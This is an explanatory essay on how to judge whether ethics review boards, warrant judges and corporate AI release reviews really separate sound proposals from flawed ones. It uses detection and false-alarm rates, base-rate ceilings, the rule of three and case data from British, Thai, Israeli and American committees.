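# Ethics review boards: whether their decisions separate sound proposals from unsound ones, and how to detect rubber-stamp approval

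## What review boards decide and how a proposal reaches them

A review board is any body that decides, case by case, whether other people's proposals meet a standard before they may go ahead. The proposal might be a drug trial, an experiment on mice, a police search of someone's home or the release of a new AI model. The best-known boards are the committees that review medical and psychological research. Their legal basis in the United States is the National Research Act of 1974, which Congress passed after the press exposed the Tuskegee syphilis study. For nearly thirty years after penicillin became the standard treatment, the US Public Health Service did not offer it to the men in the study who had syphilis.

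Boards of this kind tend to approve what they review. De Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley found in *Unwarranted Warrants?* (2025) that Utah judges eventually approved 98% of the search-warrant applications that police did not withdraw. Officers may know the legal standard and seldom request a search that fails it, or judges may be reading quickly and signing some applications they should send back. The researchers think both are happening, but they had no independent count of how many applications deserved approval, so the approval rate alone can't show how well the judges screen them.

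### Who sits, who submits, who can overrule

Research ethics committees review studies on human beings. They are called institutional review boards, or IRBs, in American law and may be called "research ethics committees" or "independent ethics committees" elsewhere, as *Ethical considerations for researchers developing and testing minimal-risk devices* explains. About 1,800 organisations run some 2,300 IRBs in the United States, according to *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), a report by GAO, the office that audits federal programmes for Congress. An IRB has at least five members from different backgrounds, and at least one non-scientist must attend meetings of the full board. Members may not review studies in which they have a conflicting interest. The researcher submits a protocol, or detailed plan of the study, and the board asks whether it minimises risks, gives participants enough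 information to consent, selects them fairly and protects their data.

Most of these boards belong to the university, hospital or agency whose research they review. Others are independent businesses that charge a fee, and their share of reviews of investigational drug research rose from 25% in 2012 to 48% in 2021. Under federal rules, an institution's officials can block a study that the board has approved but cannot approve one that it has turned down. Two federal agencies inspect the boards, mostly to see whether they follow the regulations. One of them, the Office for Human Research Protections, told GAO that it aims for three or four routine inspections a year.

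Animal-use committees do similar work for experiments on animals. In the United States, the Animal Welfare Act requires research facilities to have a committee that includes a veterinarian and someone from outside the institution. Scientists submit their protocols to the committee, which checks whether the procedures minimize pain and distress and whether the scientists have considered less painful alternatives. Here too, officials can stop an experiment the committee has approved but cannot authorize one it has refused.

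A judge who reviews a warrant application acts as a one-member review board. A police officer submits a sworn statement, the affidavit, and the judge decides whether it shows probable cause, meaning facts that would lead a prudent person to believe that a search of the place will turn up evidence of a crime. Nobody argues the other side, because the person whose home the police want to search does not know about the application. A trial judge can later throw out evidence from a bad warrant, but this seldom happens, so the first judge's decision is usually the only one. de Figueiredo and colleagues cite an older study of 7,500 criminal cases in nine counties, in which motions to exclude physical evidence succeeded in 0.69% of cases.

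The fourth kind of board conducts deployment reviews, in which a company decides internally whether it may release or sell a product, a model or a particular use of one. The people who submit proposals and the people who decide on them are colleagues. At OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, a group of internal leaders called the Safety Advisory Group examines whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm (*Updating our Preparedness Framework*). The group can recommend release, more testing or stronger protections. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leadership may then approve or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board of directors oversees the decision. OpenAI's executives can therefore go ahead against their reviewers' advice, while university officials cannot approve research that the ethics committee has refused.

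### One proposal from first phone call to final report

Suppose a psychiatrist at an American university wants to know whether a sleep-tracking wristband can predict relapse in depression. She plans to have forty patients stop taking their antidepressants for six weeks and wear the band. Her draft includes no plan for patients who become suicidal. An ethics committee applying its own criteria should not approve the study as written, because it omits an obvious precaution that would reduce the risk.

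A researcher's first contact with the board is probably informal. Many committees publish guidance and contact details for researchers with questions, so she calls the office, and a member of staff tells her that the board will never accept her plan without safety checks. She may add them, or she may decide that they make the study too expensive and drop it. If she drops it, review has stopped an unsound study, but the board has no record of an application or a refusal. Companies offer similar informal advice. Microsoft's *Our 2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) describes "hands-on counseling" for high-impact and higher-risk uses of AI, alongside the formal review before release. If a product team gives up after such a conversation, its project may not appear in any count of refusals.

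If she does apply, someone must first decide how much review the study needs. US rules exempt some research, such as anonymous surveys. A single experienced board member can review certain studies that pose no more than minimal risk, roughly that of daily life or a routine examination. This is called expedited review. The rest go to a meeting of the full board. Federal guidance says that researchers should not decide whether their own studies are exempt. The wristband study belongs before the full board. But if the application dwells on the wristband and mentions the medication only in passing, a hurried reader might mistake it for a minimal-risk study and send it to expedited review. It would then bypass the full board without anyone having considered the flaw. A screening office can also return an application as incomplete, and the applicant receives no decision unless they complete it.

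Suppose the study does reach the full board. The board can approve it, require changes or reject it, and some boards can also defer a decision until they have seen a better version. A board that finds the plan unacceptable has little need to reject it, because it can send it back. In this case, the board requests two changes. The psychiatrist must rewrite the consent form in plainer language, and a clinician must see every patient weekly and restart the medication at the first sign of danger. Only the second is a substantive condition, which is a required change that alters the study's risk, scope, safeguards or consent. A new consent form can also be substantive if the old one hid a risk, but here the board only wants shorter sentences. A tally of "changes requested" would count both changes the same way.

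The investigator can then make the changes and resubmit, withdraw, or not answer, and this is the stage at which refusals are most easily missed. *Decision Letters from a Kyrgyz Research Ethics Committee* found no rejections among the committee's decisions from 2018 to 2022, but one application sent back for reconsideration was never resubmitted. In France, among the protocols that *The activity of French Research Ethics Committees* left out of its sample for 1994, applicants had withdrawn more before approval than the committees had rejected. *Is Your Ethics Committee Efficient?*, a self-assessment by a committee at Mahidol University in Thailand, leaves out of its decision figures any studies that the investigator withdrew or that the committee dropped after a long silence. Leaving them out is not improper, but a reader of those figures cannot tell whether the missing studies were unsound.

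Some police officers in Utah told de Figueiredo and colleagues that they also hold an application back until a more favourable judge comes on shift. The state's court administration told the researchers that it does not keep affidavits that judges deny or officers retract, so nobody can later check what was wrong with them.

The psychiatrist adds the weekly visits, and the board approves the study. The review worked as intended, because the board found a serious flaw and made her fix it. In the approval statistics, though, her study is counted the same as one that was sound from the start. If she had refused to make the change, she might have tried another board, if her university allowed it, since an American IRB can review research at places with which it has no connection. If the second board had said yes, the statistics would have included the unrepaired study as one more approval.

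A board's oversight can continue after approval. A US board must review a study that carries more than minimal risk at least once a year while the research continues, and it needs written procedures for reporting unanticipated problems. *Technical specifications for ethics review of human stem cell research* has the committee check, when a study ends, whether the actual risks exceeded those it had expected. A board could learn from this feedback that it had been too lenient. Judges get very little such feedback, and the Utah researchers think it unlikely that they find out whether the searches they approved turned up the items listed in the warrant.

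Researchers also abandon some studies after approval. *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness* (Nicholls, Hayes and colleagues, 2015) describes a follow-up of the projects that one British committee approved between 1970 and 1978. Researchers had completed 43% of them and abandoned 20%. Some of the abandoned projects presumably ran out of money or patients, and some may have been bad ideas, but the committee's records list them all as approved.

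### Terms for judging a board

Judging a board's performance requires looking separately at how it handles sound and flawed proposals. A proposal is seriously flawed if, by the board's own written criteria, it should not go ahead as submitted. The base rate is the share of submitted proposals that are seriously flawed. The detection rate is the share of seriously flawed proposals that the board refuses or makes the applicant repair, so the wristband study counts as a detection even though the board approved it in the end. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound proposals that the board refuses or orders changed as if they were seriously flawed, which excludes minor requests such as spelling corrections.

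Suppose a board receives 100 proposals, of which 10 are seriously flawed. It stops or repairs 8 of the 10, but also treats 9 of the 90 sound ones as flawed. The base rate is 10%, the detection rate is 80% and the false-alarm rate is 10%. The gap between the last two is the sign of discrimination, which here means the board's ability to treat sound and unsound proposals differently.

A board rubber-stamps proposals when its approvals do not depend on their merits. On average, such a board's detection rate equals its false-alarm rate. Both rates are zero if it approves every proposal unchanged. If it sends back every fifth application regardless of content, both rates are about 20%, and it is still rubber-stamping the other four, although it might look rather strict from outside.

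Two kinds of experiment can estimate these rates. In a duplicate review, two or more panels decide on the same proposal without knowing about each other. In the other kind, testers write a proposal with a known flaw, called a seeded proposal, and submit it for ordinary review to see whether the board notices the flaw.

### Three questions that are easy to run together

People who call a review board a rubber stamp may mean any of three things, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

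The complaint may be that the board does not distinguish sound proposals from unsound ones, as judged by its own written criteria. For example, the criteria may require risks to be as low as possible, yet the board may treat a study with needless risks the same as one without them.

A board can pass that test and still apply the wrong standard. It might perfectly sort applications by how clearly they explain the risks without ever asking whether the risks are worth taking. People who agree on the wording of a standard may also disagree about how much it requires. A 1982 survey, cited by de Figueiredo and colleagues, asked 166 judges how certain one must be to have probable cause. The average answer was about 45%, but individual answers ran from 10% to 90%. Two judges at opposite ends of that range could read an affidavit with equal care, agree on every fact in it and still reach opposite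 decisions. Testing them on more cases would not show which one has the law right.

A board may also improve proposals before it sees them. Officers who expect a judge to read closely have a reason to write careful affidavits and to leave the hopeless ones unwritten. The psychiatrist might have put in the weekly visits before calling anyone because she knew that a committee would ask about them. A board with this effect does much of its good before any application arrives and may have little left to refuse, so its approval rate could be high because the proposals are sound. But the effect depends on applicants believing that the board reads closely, and they could go on believing this for some time after it had stopped.

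Measuring that effect would require comparing proposals written under review with proposals written without it, or under a different kind of review, and hardly anyone has tried. Nicholls and colleagues, whose search ended in March 2014, found no controlled trial of any review procedure among 198 empirical studies of research ethics review. The 16 studies that discussed the quality or effectiveness of boards' decisions gave no working definition of either. In 2023, GAO reported that the two agencies that oversee American IRBs had still not assessed how well the boards protect people, partly because no validated measure existed and partly because a board is only one of several safeguards around a study.

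## What an approval rate can and cannot show

A board is a rubber stamp if it would approve a bad proposal as readily as a good one. A board's approval rate shows only how often it approved the proposals it received. If few of those were bad, a careful board and a careless one can have the same rate.

### Three boards with a thousand proposals each

Suppose three boards each receive 1,000 proposals in a year.

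Of the 1,000 proposals submitted to the lottery board, 20 are seriously flawed. The members don't read any of them, but they think a board should refuse some proposals, so they choose 20 at random to refuse. On average, their choices will include 0.4 of the flawed proposals, and about two times in three they will include none.

The careful board also receives 20 flawed proposals. Its members read everything and refuse exactly those 20.

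The feared board is known to be strict, so people with flawed plans fix them or stay away. As a result, all 1,000 proposals it receives are sound, and it approves every one.

| Board | Flawed proposals received | Flawed proposals approved | Approval rate | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 20 | 19.6 on average | 98% | 2% | 2% |
| Careful | 20 | 0 | 98% | 100% | 0% |
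| Feared | 0 | 0 | 100% | nothing to detect | 0% |

The lottery board has the same approval rate as the careful board, which makes no mistakes. Yet someone who volunteers for a study the lottery board approved has a 2% chance of joining a seriously flawed one, the same as if there were no board.

The feared board's approval rate looks the most suspicious of the three, yet none of the studies it approves are flawed. A board whose members approve every proposal they receive would have the same record.

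### A ceiling on the detection rate

An approval rate becomes more useful when somebody also knows the base rate of flawed proposals. Say that a board "acts on" a proposal when it refuses it or makes the applicant repair it. The proposals it acts on are either flawed ones it caught or sound ones it treated as flawed, so:

share acted on = (base rate × detection rate) + (share of sound proposals × false-alarm rate)

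A reader who has only the approval rate knows roughly what is on the left and nothing on the right. Many combinations of the three unknown rates fit, which is how the lottery board and the careful board can have the same figure. But the false-alarm part cannot be less than zero. If we drop it and divide by the base rate, we get a ceiling:

detection rate ≤ share acted on ÷ base rate

Suppose 5% of proposals are flawed and a board acts on 1% of proposals. Out of 1,000 proposals, 50 are flawed and the board acts on 10. Even if all 10 are flawed, the board catches only a fifth of the flawed proposals, and the other 40 go ahead. If 5 of the 10 are sound, it catches only a tenth.

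The ceiling on a board's detection rate can show that the board is missing flaws, but not that it is catching them. The lottery board acts on 2% of proposals and 2% are flawed, so its ceiling is 100%, but its actual detection rate is 2%.

A board's detection rate, the share of flawed proposals it acts on, has to include repairs as well as refusals. Suppose a board receives 50 flawed proposals, refuses none, and makes 45 of the applicants fix the flaw. Its detection rate is 90%, but someone who counted only refusals would calculate zero. Applications that people withdrew after the board objected belong in the count for the same reason.

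It is often hard to tell from a record whether a change repaired a serious flaw or only tidied the wording, so it is safer to count every doubtful change. Counting some spelling corrections makes the ceiling too high, and so less useful, but still true, while omitting real repairs could make it false. Published figures that list modified applications as well as denied ones, as American courts' statistics on foreign-intelligence surveillance do, are therefore much more useful than a count of denials alone.

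The base rate is harder to get. It can't be estimated from a board's refusals, because a board that overlooks flaws will also undercount them. The most direct method is to have outside readers judge a random sample of proposals by the board's written criteria, without knowing the board's decisions. They need the versions first submitted, because the approved versions no longer contain the flaws that the board repaired. This method would be impossible for search warrants in Utah, because the courts don't keep the affidavits that judges deny.

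The sample does not need to be very large. If outside readers find serious flaws in 10 of 200 proposals, the estimated base rate is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2.4% to 9%. Across that range, a board that acts on 1% of proposals can catch at most 11% to 42% of the flawed ones, so even at the upper figure it misses more than half of them.

Later investigations can also give a minimum for the number of flawed proposals a board missed. Suppose a board rejected or required changes to 10 of 1,000 proposals, and inspectors later find 30 approved proposals that should not have gone ahead as submitted. The board caught at most 10 flawed proposals and missed at least 30, so its detection rate is at most a quarter. The inspectors would have to judge each proposal by what the board could have known at the time rather than by the study's outcome, because some sound studies go badly and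 many flawed ones harm nobody.

Outside readers make mistakes too, and adding more readers only partly helps. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026) models how scientific peer review might cope with a flood of papers. It separates errors peculiar to one reader, which average out when several people read the same paper, from errors common to all readers, which remain however many people read it. If the outside readers trained in the same field as the board and share its blind spots, they will underestimate the base rate, and the board will look better than it is.

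The readers may also be stricter than the board. Judges disagree about how much probable cause requires, and a strict reader would judge many warrants flawed. The ceiling would then reflect a disagreement about the standard. As a precaution, the readers and the board could agree beforehand on worked examples of what counts as a serious flaw.

### How much a yes or no can tell

Information theory has a measure of how much a board's approval should change your mind about whether a proposal is sound. Doctors face the same question when they get a test result. *A Review of the Application of Information Theory to Clinical Diagnostic Testing* calculates how much a test can be expected to reduce uncertainty about whether a patient has a disease. It measures this in bits, where one bit is the amount you learn from seeing the result of a fair coin toss. In the review's example, a test has three possible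 results, which provide 0.227, 0.343 and 0.625 bits. The average, weighted by how often each result occurs, is 0.345 bits.

For a review board, the flaw takes the place of the disease and the base rate takes the place of the patient's risk before the test. A decision can't carry more information about the proposal than there was uncertainty about the decision. If the board approves a share p of proposals, the most that an average yes-or-no decision can tell is:

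−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p) bits

A board's decision on a proposal conveys at most 1 bit of information when the board approves half of what it sees, 0.14 bits when it approves 98%, and 0.011 bits when it approves 99.9%. At the two higher rates, anyone could guess the decision in advance and be right nearly every time, so learning it adds very little.

Most boards will fall well short of the maximum. The careful board reaches it because its decisions match the proposals' merits exactly, while the lottery board's decisions carry no information about them. The board from the previous section that caught 8 of the 10 flawed proposals among 100, and wrongly acted on 9 sound ones, falls in between. It acts on 17% of proposals, so its decisions could carry up to 0.66 bits each, but its mistakes reduce this to about 0.16.

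The feared board's decisions also carry zero bits of information about whether a proposal is sound, because everyone who applies there has a sound one. A board's decisions can therefore carry little information even if the board does a lot of good by scaring off people with unsound proposals.

Bits also don't measure what is at stake. A board that stops one lethal trial in a thousand gives very little information per decision but may still be worth its cost many times over. The calculation covers only the yes or no, and a reader could learn far more from a letter that explains which risks the board considered and what it made the applicant change.

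### When a board has refused nothing

Some boards, like the Kyrgyz committee, have no refusals to count, but a short run of approvals is weak evidence that a board never refuses.

Surgeons have a similar problem after performing an operation many times without a disaster. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended a formula known as the rule of three, which they credit to Hanley. If an event has not happened in n cases, and n is more than 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n. For a board with no refusals in 300 cases, the upper limit for the probability of a refusal is about 3/300, or 1%.

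If a board approves every proposal in a run, dividing 3 by the number of proposals gives an approximate 95% upper limit on its refusal probability. For 300 approvals, the limit is 1%. A board that refuses each proposal with a probability of 1% has about a 5% chance of approving 300 in a row (0.99^300). At a refusal probability of 0.5%, the chance is 22%, so such a run would be unremarkable. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. The calculation assumes that the board's decisions are independent and that its refusal probability stays constant.

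This limit applies to all the proposals the board received, most of which were probably sound, but the detection rate depends only on the flawed ones. Suppose outside readers establish that 15 of the 300 proposals were seriously flawed, and that the board approved all 15 unchanged. Then the 95% upper limit on its detection rate is about 18%, which is strong evidence that the board misses most flawed proposals. If only 3 were flawed, the limit is 63%, because a board that catches six in ten flawed proposals could still miss three in a row by chance.

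People can also misuse the limit by treating it as an estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2022) warns that an upper 95% bound, which people often choose to be conservative, may backfire when they use it in later predictions or decisions. If the worry is rubber-stamping, assuming a 1% refusal rate favors the board and so isn't conservative, since 1% is near the highest rate consistent with the record.

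The paper recommends starting from existing knowledge and stating the remaining uncertainty. Even a starting point meant to express ignorance affects the estimate. If you begin by treating every refusal rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, then after 300 approvals and no refusals, your estimate of the refusal rate is 0.33%. With another common starting point, the Jeffreys prior, it is 0.17%. The 300 cases can't show which starting point is better. The refusal rates of similar boards would be a more sensible starting point.

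### Does the board deter bad proposals?

A serious defense of a board that approves nearly everything is that applicants may have fixed or abandoned their bad proposals before the board saw them.

Researchers who watched company boards at work disagreed about how much the boards disciplined chief executives, according to the survey *The Role of Boards of Directors in Corporate Governance* (Adams, Hermalin and Weisbach, 2008). Mace (1971) thought boards disciplined executives largely because the executives knew they would periodically have to appear before a group of their peers. Lorsch and MacIver (1989) thought directors were too passive to provide much discipline. Both studies described boards that seldom objected to anything, so a count of objections could hardly have shown which view was right.

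The best formal version of the argument comes from work on scientific journals. *Screening, sorting, and the feedback cycles that imperil peer review* (Bergstrom and Gross, 2026) models authors who each have some private sense of how good their paper is. Submitting takes time and effort, so they submit only if the reward of publication, multiplied by the chance of acceptance, outweighs that effort. If the reward is worth five times the effort, an author with less than a one-in-five chance won't submit.

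Bergstrom and Gross then consider an extreme version of this, in which authors know exactly how good their papers are and can try as many equally good journals as they like. A paper with a one-in-five chance at each journal has an 89% chance of acceptance within ten attempts and a 99% chance within twenty. Acceptance takes five attempts on average, which is exactly as many as it is worth to the author. A weaker paper would take more attempts on average than acceptance is worth. Authors therefore submit only the best papers, exactly as many as the journals have room for, and the journals eventually publish every one. The reviewers' only effect is to deter the other authors from submitting.

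*A System-Level Analysis of Conference Peer Review* (2023) reaches a similar result for academic conferences that let authors resubmit. A conference that sets its bar at the quality it wants will accept some substandard papers, because authors can keep trying until they get generous reviewers. In the model, the best policy can be one that rejects many papers in each round but eventually accepts every paper submitted.

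So a final approval rate of 100% is compatible with excellent selection. But the journals and conferences in these models reject papers all the time, and the final rate leaves out those rejections only because authors submit again. The models support a board with a high final approval rate, but much less so if the board has hardly ever objected to anything.

Deterrence alone could explain a record with no refusals and no repairs only if applicants knew whether their own proposals were flawed and were confident that the board would notice. But applicants overlook things. The psychiatrist with the wristband study may not have thought about what would happen if a patient became suicidal, and a board's reputation cannot deter someone from a mistake they don't know they are making. Even a strict and famous board should therefore receive some flawed proposals. If it has acted on none in several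 years, deterrence is a poor explanation, unless its staff are catching the flaws in informal conversations before applicants submit.

Deterrence also depends on what happens to an applicant when the board catches the flaw. Suppose the psychiatrist does know that her study needs weekly visits. The study is worth 100 to her in some unit, and including the visits would take 20 off that. If a refusal is final, leaving them out risks the whole 100 to save 20, so she will include them as long as the board catches more than a fifth of such omissions. The strongest point in favour of deterrence is that, when refusals are final, even a rather inattentive board can keep out flaws that are easy to fix.

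But ethics committees usually send a proposal back for changes, which changes the calculation. If she leaves the visits out and the board notices, she has to add them and is delayed by a few weeks. The delay might lose her another 2, for a total loss of 22. If the board doesn't notice, she loses nothing. If she includes the visits from the start, she loses 20 for certain, so she does better to leave them out unless the board catches more than 91% of such omissions. Most researchers are not this calculating about their patients' safety, and many would include the visits whatever the board did, in which case the researchers deserve the credit and the board has deterred nobody.

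Peer review draws similar complaints. *Auctions and Peer Prediction for Academic Peer Review* (2021) argues that when reviewers' decisions are noisy and resubmitting is free, authors may submit premature work and try again elsewhere with minor tweaks. Bergstrom and Gross suggest that authors who expect a request for revisions may polish their manuscripts less before submitting.

A board could try to deter weak proposals by making applications more expensive. *Hidden Actions and Hidden Information in Peer Review* (Mu, 2024) describes a simple case in which a journal sets a submission fee just high enough that researchers with low-quality papers no longer find it worthwhile to submit. This can work if weak papers have a lower chance of acceptance than strong ones. If the journal accepted everything, and publication were worth the same to everyone, any fee would deter weak and strong papers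 equally. A board therefore can't deter bad proposals for long unless it can recognise them.

Bergstrom and Gross show how peer review can stop deterring weak submissions. When reviews become less accurate, researchers with weaker papers have a better chance of acceptance and submit more of them, which overloads reviewers and makes their judgements even worse. The model describes journals competing for the best papers with a limited number of places. Most ethics committees have no quota, so its numerical results do not apply to them. The incentive probably does, because applicants who hear that a committee has stopped reading closely have less reason to prepare their proposals carefully.

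A board may also be unanimous because its members keep their doubts to themselves. *Board effectiveness and board dissent* (Warther, 1998) models a company board in which each director privately receives some evidence about the quality of management. As Adams and colleagues describe the model, a director who reports bad news risks losing the seat if the other directors disagree, which gives directors a reason to stay quiet. An outsider who saw only the votes could mistake a board whose members are afraid to object for one that receives only good proposals.

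Success can also weaken a board. In a model by Hermalin and Weisbach, described in the same survey, a chief executive with good results becomes hard to replace and uses that bargaining power to get a less independent board, which is less likely to look for further evidence about the executive's ability. If something similar happens on review boards, a long run of good proposals could lead members to stop checking.

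Several findings would count against deterrence as the explanation for a particular board's approval rate. The clearest would be serious flaws in the proposals it approved, because a board that deters bad proposals should receive few of them. It would also count against deterrence if the board failed to notice a flawed proposal that did arrive. Newcomers who don't yet know the board's reputation should also have more trouble getting approval than experienced applicants. If they get approval just as easily, the board's reputation probably has little effect.

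Applicants may also react to a strict reviewer by going elsewhere. A strict judge's reputation led some Utah officers to wait for a more favourable judge, but it did not stop the search.

### Boards that refuse a great deal

A low approval rate can mislead just as easily. Suppose again that 20 of 1,000 proposals are seriously flawed, and that a board refuses 200. Its approval rate is 80% whichever proposals it refuses. It might have refused all 20 flawed proposals and 180 sound ones. It might have picked the 200 at random, in which case it caught about 4 flawed ones. Or it might dislike unfamiliar methods and have refused 200 sound proposals while approving every flawed one.

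Here the figure establishes only that the board makes mistakes. Only 20 proposals were flawed, so at least 180 of the 200 refusals were wrong, a false-alarm rate of at least 18%. Whenever a board refuses more proposals than are flawed, at least the excess refusals are of sound proposals. A high refusal rate is a good sign only if the base rate of flawed proposals is also high, which the board's own figures cannot show.

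In *Board structures around the world*, Gillette, Noe and Rebello tested different structures for company boards in an experiment. Two-tier boards were good at avoiding policies that served insiders at the institution's expense, but they tended to destroy value because they were too conservative and frequently rejected good projects.

Refusals can rise because reviewing has got worse. Bergstrom and Gross analyse an extreme case in which only the best papers enter the system. In that case, noisier reviews lower each paper's chance at any one journal, so authors have to submit more times before a journal accepts them, and the rejection rate rises although the papers are as good as before. A company that cites its refusals as evidence of careful vetting, as the Israeli spyware maker NSO Group has done, would need to show which customers it refused and how they differed from those it accepted.

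## Count the changes, conditions and withdrawals behind the final approvals

Dixon-Woods, Foy and colleagues (2016), in *Can an ethics officer role reduce delays in research ethics approval?*, report the first decisions that Britain's research ethics committees made on applications that came before a full meeting in 2015. The committees approved 5% outright and 19% with minor conditions, refused 5%, and sent 71% back for the applicant to revise and resubmit. They later approved 99.9% of those sent back. The final approval rate alone might suggest a rubber stamp because it leaves out the revisions the committees asked for first.

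A board that eventually approves nearly every proposal may still be doing its job by requiring revisions first. To find out, we need to know which proposals it made applicants revise and what they had to change.

### Rebuild the record one study at a time

Annual totals are a poor starting point, because a year's approvals don't all come from that year's applications. The Health Research Authority, which runs England's ethics committees, reviewed 110 applications to use confidential patient information in 2024–25 and approved 118, according to its *What we did infographic* (2025). That would be an approval rate of 107%, presumably because some of the approved applications had arrived the year before.

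It is better to give each study one row, running from the first submission to approval, refusal, withdrawal or exemption. The row should hold every version of the proposal, the first decision, each change the board requested and the applicant's replies. Linking the versions helps prevent miscounts. In the system that Dixon-Woods and colleagues studied, applicants who wanted to correct an application before the meeting had to formally withdraw it and submit it again. A tally of forms could therefore count the same study twice, once as withdrawn and once as approved.

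First reviews also have to be counted separately from reviews of studies already under way. *Ethical issues in research involving minority populations* (Adams, Wongwit and colleagues, 2013) reports that the Mahidol University committee in Thailand refused 6 of 291 new proposals (2.1%). But the paper's table shows only two refusals of new proposals (0.7%). The other four were of amendments or renewals for existing studies.

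Proposals can be withdrawn or closed more often than they are refused. *Is Your Ethics Committee Efficient?* reports that of the 278 new studies submitted to the same Thai committee between January 2010 and September 2013, investigators withdrew 6 and the committee closed 8 after waiting over six months for a reply. Together, these made up 5% of the total, while the committee refused 2% of clinical studies and 1% of the rest. Adams and colleagues also cite figures from Brazil, where 1.7% of protocols were not approved and another 7.4% were "removed/filed".

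The six Thai withdrawals had to do with money, study sites and feasibility, so they shouldn't be counted as bad proposals that review stopped. The eight silent applicants are harder to classify. They may have given up because they couldn't meet the committee's demands, or because they had moved to another job. It makes sense to look up what the committee had asked of each one, and to calculate the results twice, once counting the unexplained cases as stopped by the board and once leaving them out.

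Some proposals never reach the board. The Israeli military's ethics committee has an advisory office that screens proposals and helps researchers prepare them. From 2013 to 2015 the office received 377 proposals, set aside 35 that needed no ethics approval and turned down 13 that it considered beyond repair. The committee then refused 19 of the remaining 329, or 6%. Together, the office and the committee refused 32 of the 377, or 8%. The office also improved many of the proposals it passed on, but measuring how much would require the earlier drafts.

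A change in screening can distort comparisons over time. Since December 2023, British applicants have had to meet quality standards for the information they give participants, and staff check the documents before a committee sees them, according to the Health Research Authority's *Annual report research ethics committees RECs England*. If committees now ask for fewer corrections to information sheets, the reason may be this earlier check rather than greater leniency.

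The record should also show which route each study took. About 30% of British applications in 2025 went through a lighter process for studies without serious ethical issues, according to the Health Research Authority's *Proportionate Review*. If the small sub-committees that handle these applications find a serious issue, they can give "no opinion", which is neither an approval nor a refusal, and pass the study to a full meeting. Such a referral is a sign that the sub-committee read the application.

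### First decisions and final outcomes

Many committees send most proposals back. Dixon-Woods and colleagues followed 24 committees in England and Wales from May to November in 2012 and 2013. Six had help from an ethics officer in the second year, and the other 18 served as a comparison. The committees approved between 26% and 33% of applications at first review, depending on the group and the year. The committees in Africa and South America that Adams and colleagues compared with the Thai committee sent back 80–90% of new protocols.

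Some American boards have asked for less. The National Academies' *Selected Studies of IRB Operations* summarises a 1984 study by Chlebowski of one board at a teaching hospital. The board considered 168 new protocols in a year. It refused none but deferred 13 because the design seemed unlikely to answer the research question, lay members worried about the participants, or the consent form had major problems. Researchers revised nine of the deferred protocols, which the board then approved, and dropped the other four.

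| Board | First decision on new proposals | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| British committees, full meetings, 2015 | 5% approved outright, 19% approved with conditions, 71% sent back, 5% refused | 99.9% of those sent back won approval |
| Thai committee, 2009–12 (291 proposals) | 4% approved outright, 92% sent back, 3% deferred, 0.7% refused | All of the 92% won approval |
| American teaching hospital, published 1984 (168 proposals) | 28% approved without comment, 64% approved with comments, 8% deferred, none refused | 9 of the 13 deferred won approval, 4 dropped |
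| Israeli military committee, 2013–15 (329 proposals) | First decisions not separated from final ones | 51% approved unchanged, 41% approved after revision, 6% refused, 2% exempt |

The four boards' refusals were similar, but the Israeli committee approved half its proposals unchanged, while the Thai committee approved almost none without changes.

These categories depend on local rules as well as on the proposals. In Britain, an ethics committee can give a drug trial only a provisional opinion at first review, because the applicant later receives a single combined decision from the committee and the medicines regulator. A 100% rate of provisional opinions for drug trials therefore does not measure how strict the committees are. Committees do have a choice with other studies, and in England they gave provisional opinions to 70% of those that went to a full meeting in 2023–24, compared with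 73% the year before.

English committees gave 608 drug trials a provisional opinion in 2023–24. They later approved 574 and refused 27, or 4%; the other seven had neither outcome. The Health Research Authority's *Performance report* (2026) gives the same refusal rate for drug trials in 2025–26 and describes it as consistent with earlier experience.

Committees across the UK gave 3,990 final opinions on all types of study in 2025, according to the Health Research Authority's *Research Ethics Committee review* (2026). The Authority's *New report shows levels of public involvement in health and social care* (2026) reports that 3,801 studies received a favourable opinion. If both figures count the same studies, the approval rate was roughly 95%, about the same as for full meetings in 2015.

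Some boards with high approval rates have never required changes. Barber and colleagues surveyed 300 American boards for biomedical research in 1969 and found that 34% had never modified or rejected a project. By 1974–75, when Gray, Cooke and Tannenbaum studied boards at 61 institutions, boards were modifying half of all projects or asking for more information about them. But 14% of the boards modified every study, while 22% modified no more than a third.

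### Separate substantive conditions from paperwork

Because a plain tally of changes mixes spelling corrections with new safeguards, somebody has to read the requests and sort them. A workable scheme has four codes:

- **Wording or paperwork:** the study and what participants know about it stay the same.
- **Question:** the board asks for information, and the answer changes nothing.
- **Substantive condition:** the change alters the study's risk, scope, safeguards or consent.
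- **Doubtful:** the coders cannot tell from the documents.

Real requests show where the difficulties lie.

| Request | Code | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite an information sheet in less American English (England) | Wording | Participants learn nothing new |
| Give the total volume of blood taken from each infant (Thailand) | Substantive: risk | It looks like a question, but the researchers replied by taking less blood |
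| Tell patients the risk of going without the standard treatment (Thailand) | Substantive: consent | The old information sheet left out a risk |
| Recruit from soldiers in general, not basic trainees (Israel) | Substantive: consent | Trainees are less free to refuse |
| Add a standard sentence that refusing will not affect military service (Israel) | Doubtful | It is routine wording, but a conscript may need to know it |

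Coders need the applicant's reply as well as the board's letter, as the example of the infants' blood shows. They also can't sort changes by which document they affect. A change to an information sheet may only correct the grammar, or, as with the missing treatment risk, it may tell patients something that makes them decide not to take part.

Coders should also mark whether the proposal would have met the board's written criteria without the change. For example, a board might reduce a study's scope by asking the researcher to interview 30 people instead of 40, when 40 might also have been acceptable. Only changes that fix a serious flaw count towards the detection rate.

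Two people should code every request independently, without knowing whether the board finally approved the study. Someone who knows the board eventually refused a proposal will tend to read the first objections as more serious than they were. The coders therefore receive the first version of the proposal, the board's first letter and the applicant's reply, with later decisions removed. Someone else then compares the first and final versions to check that the applicant made the promised changes.

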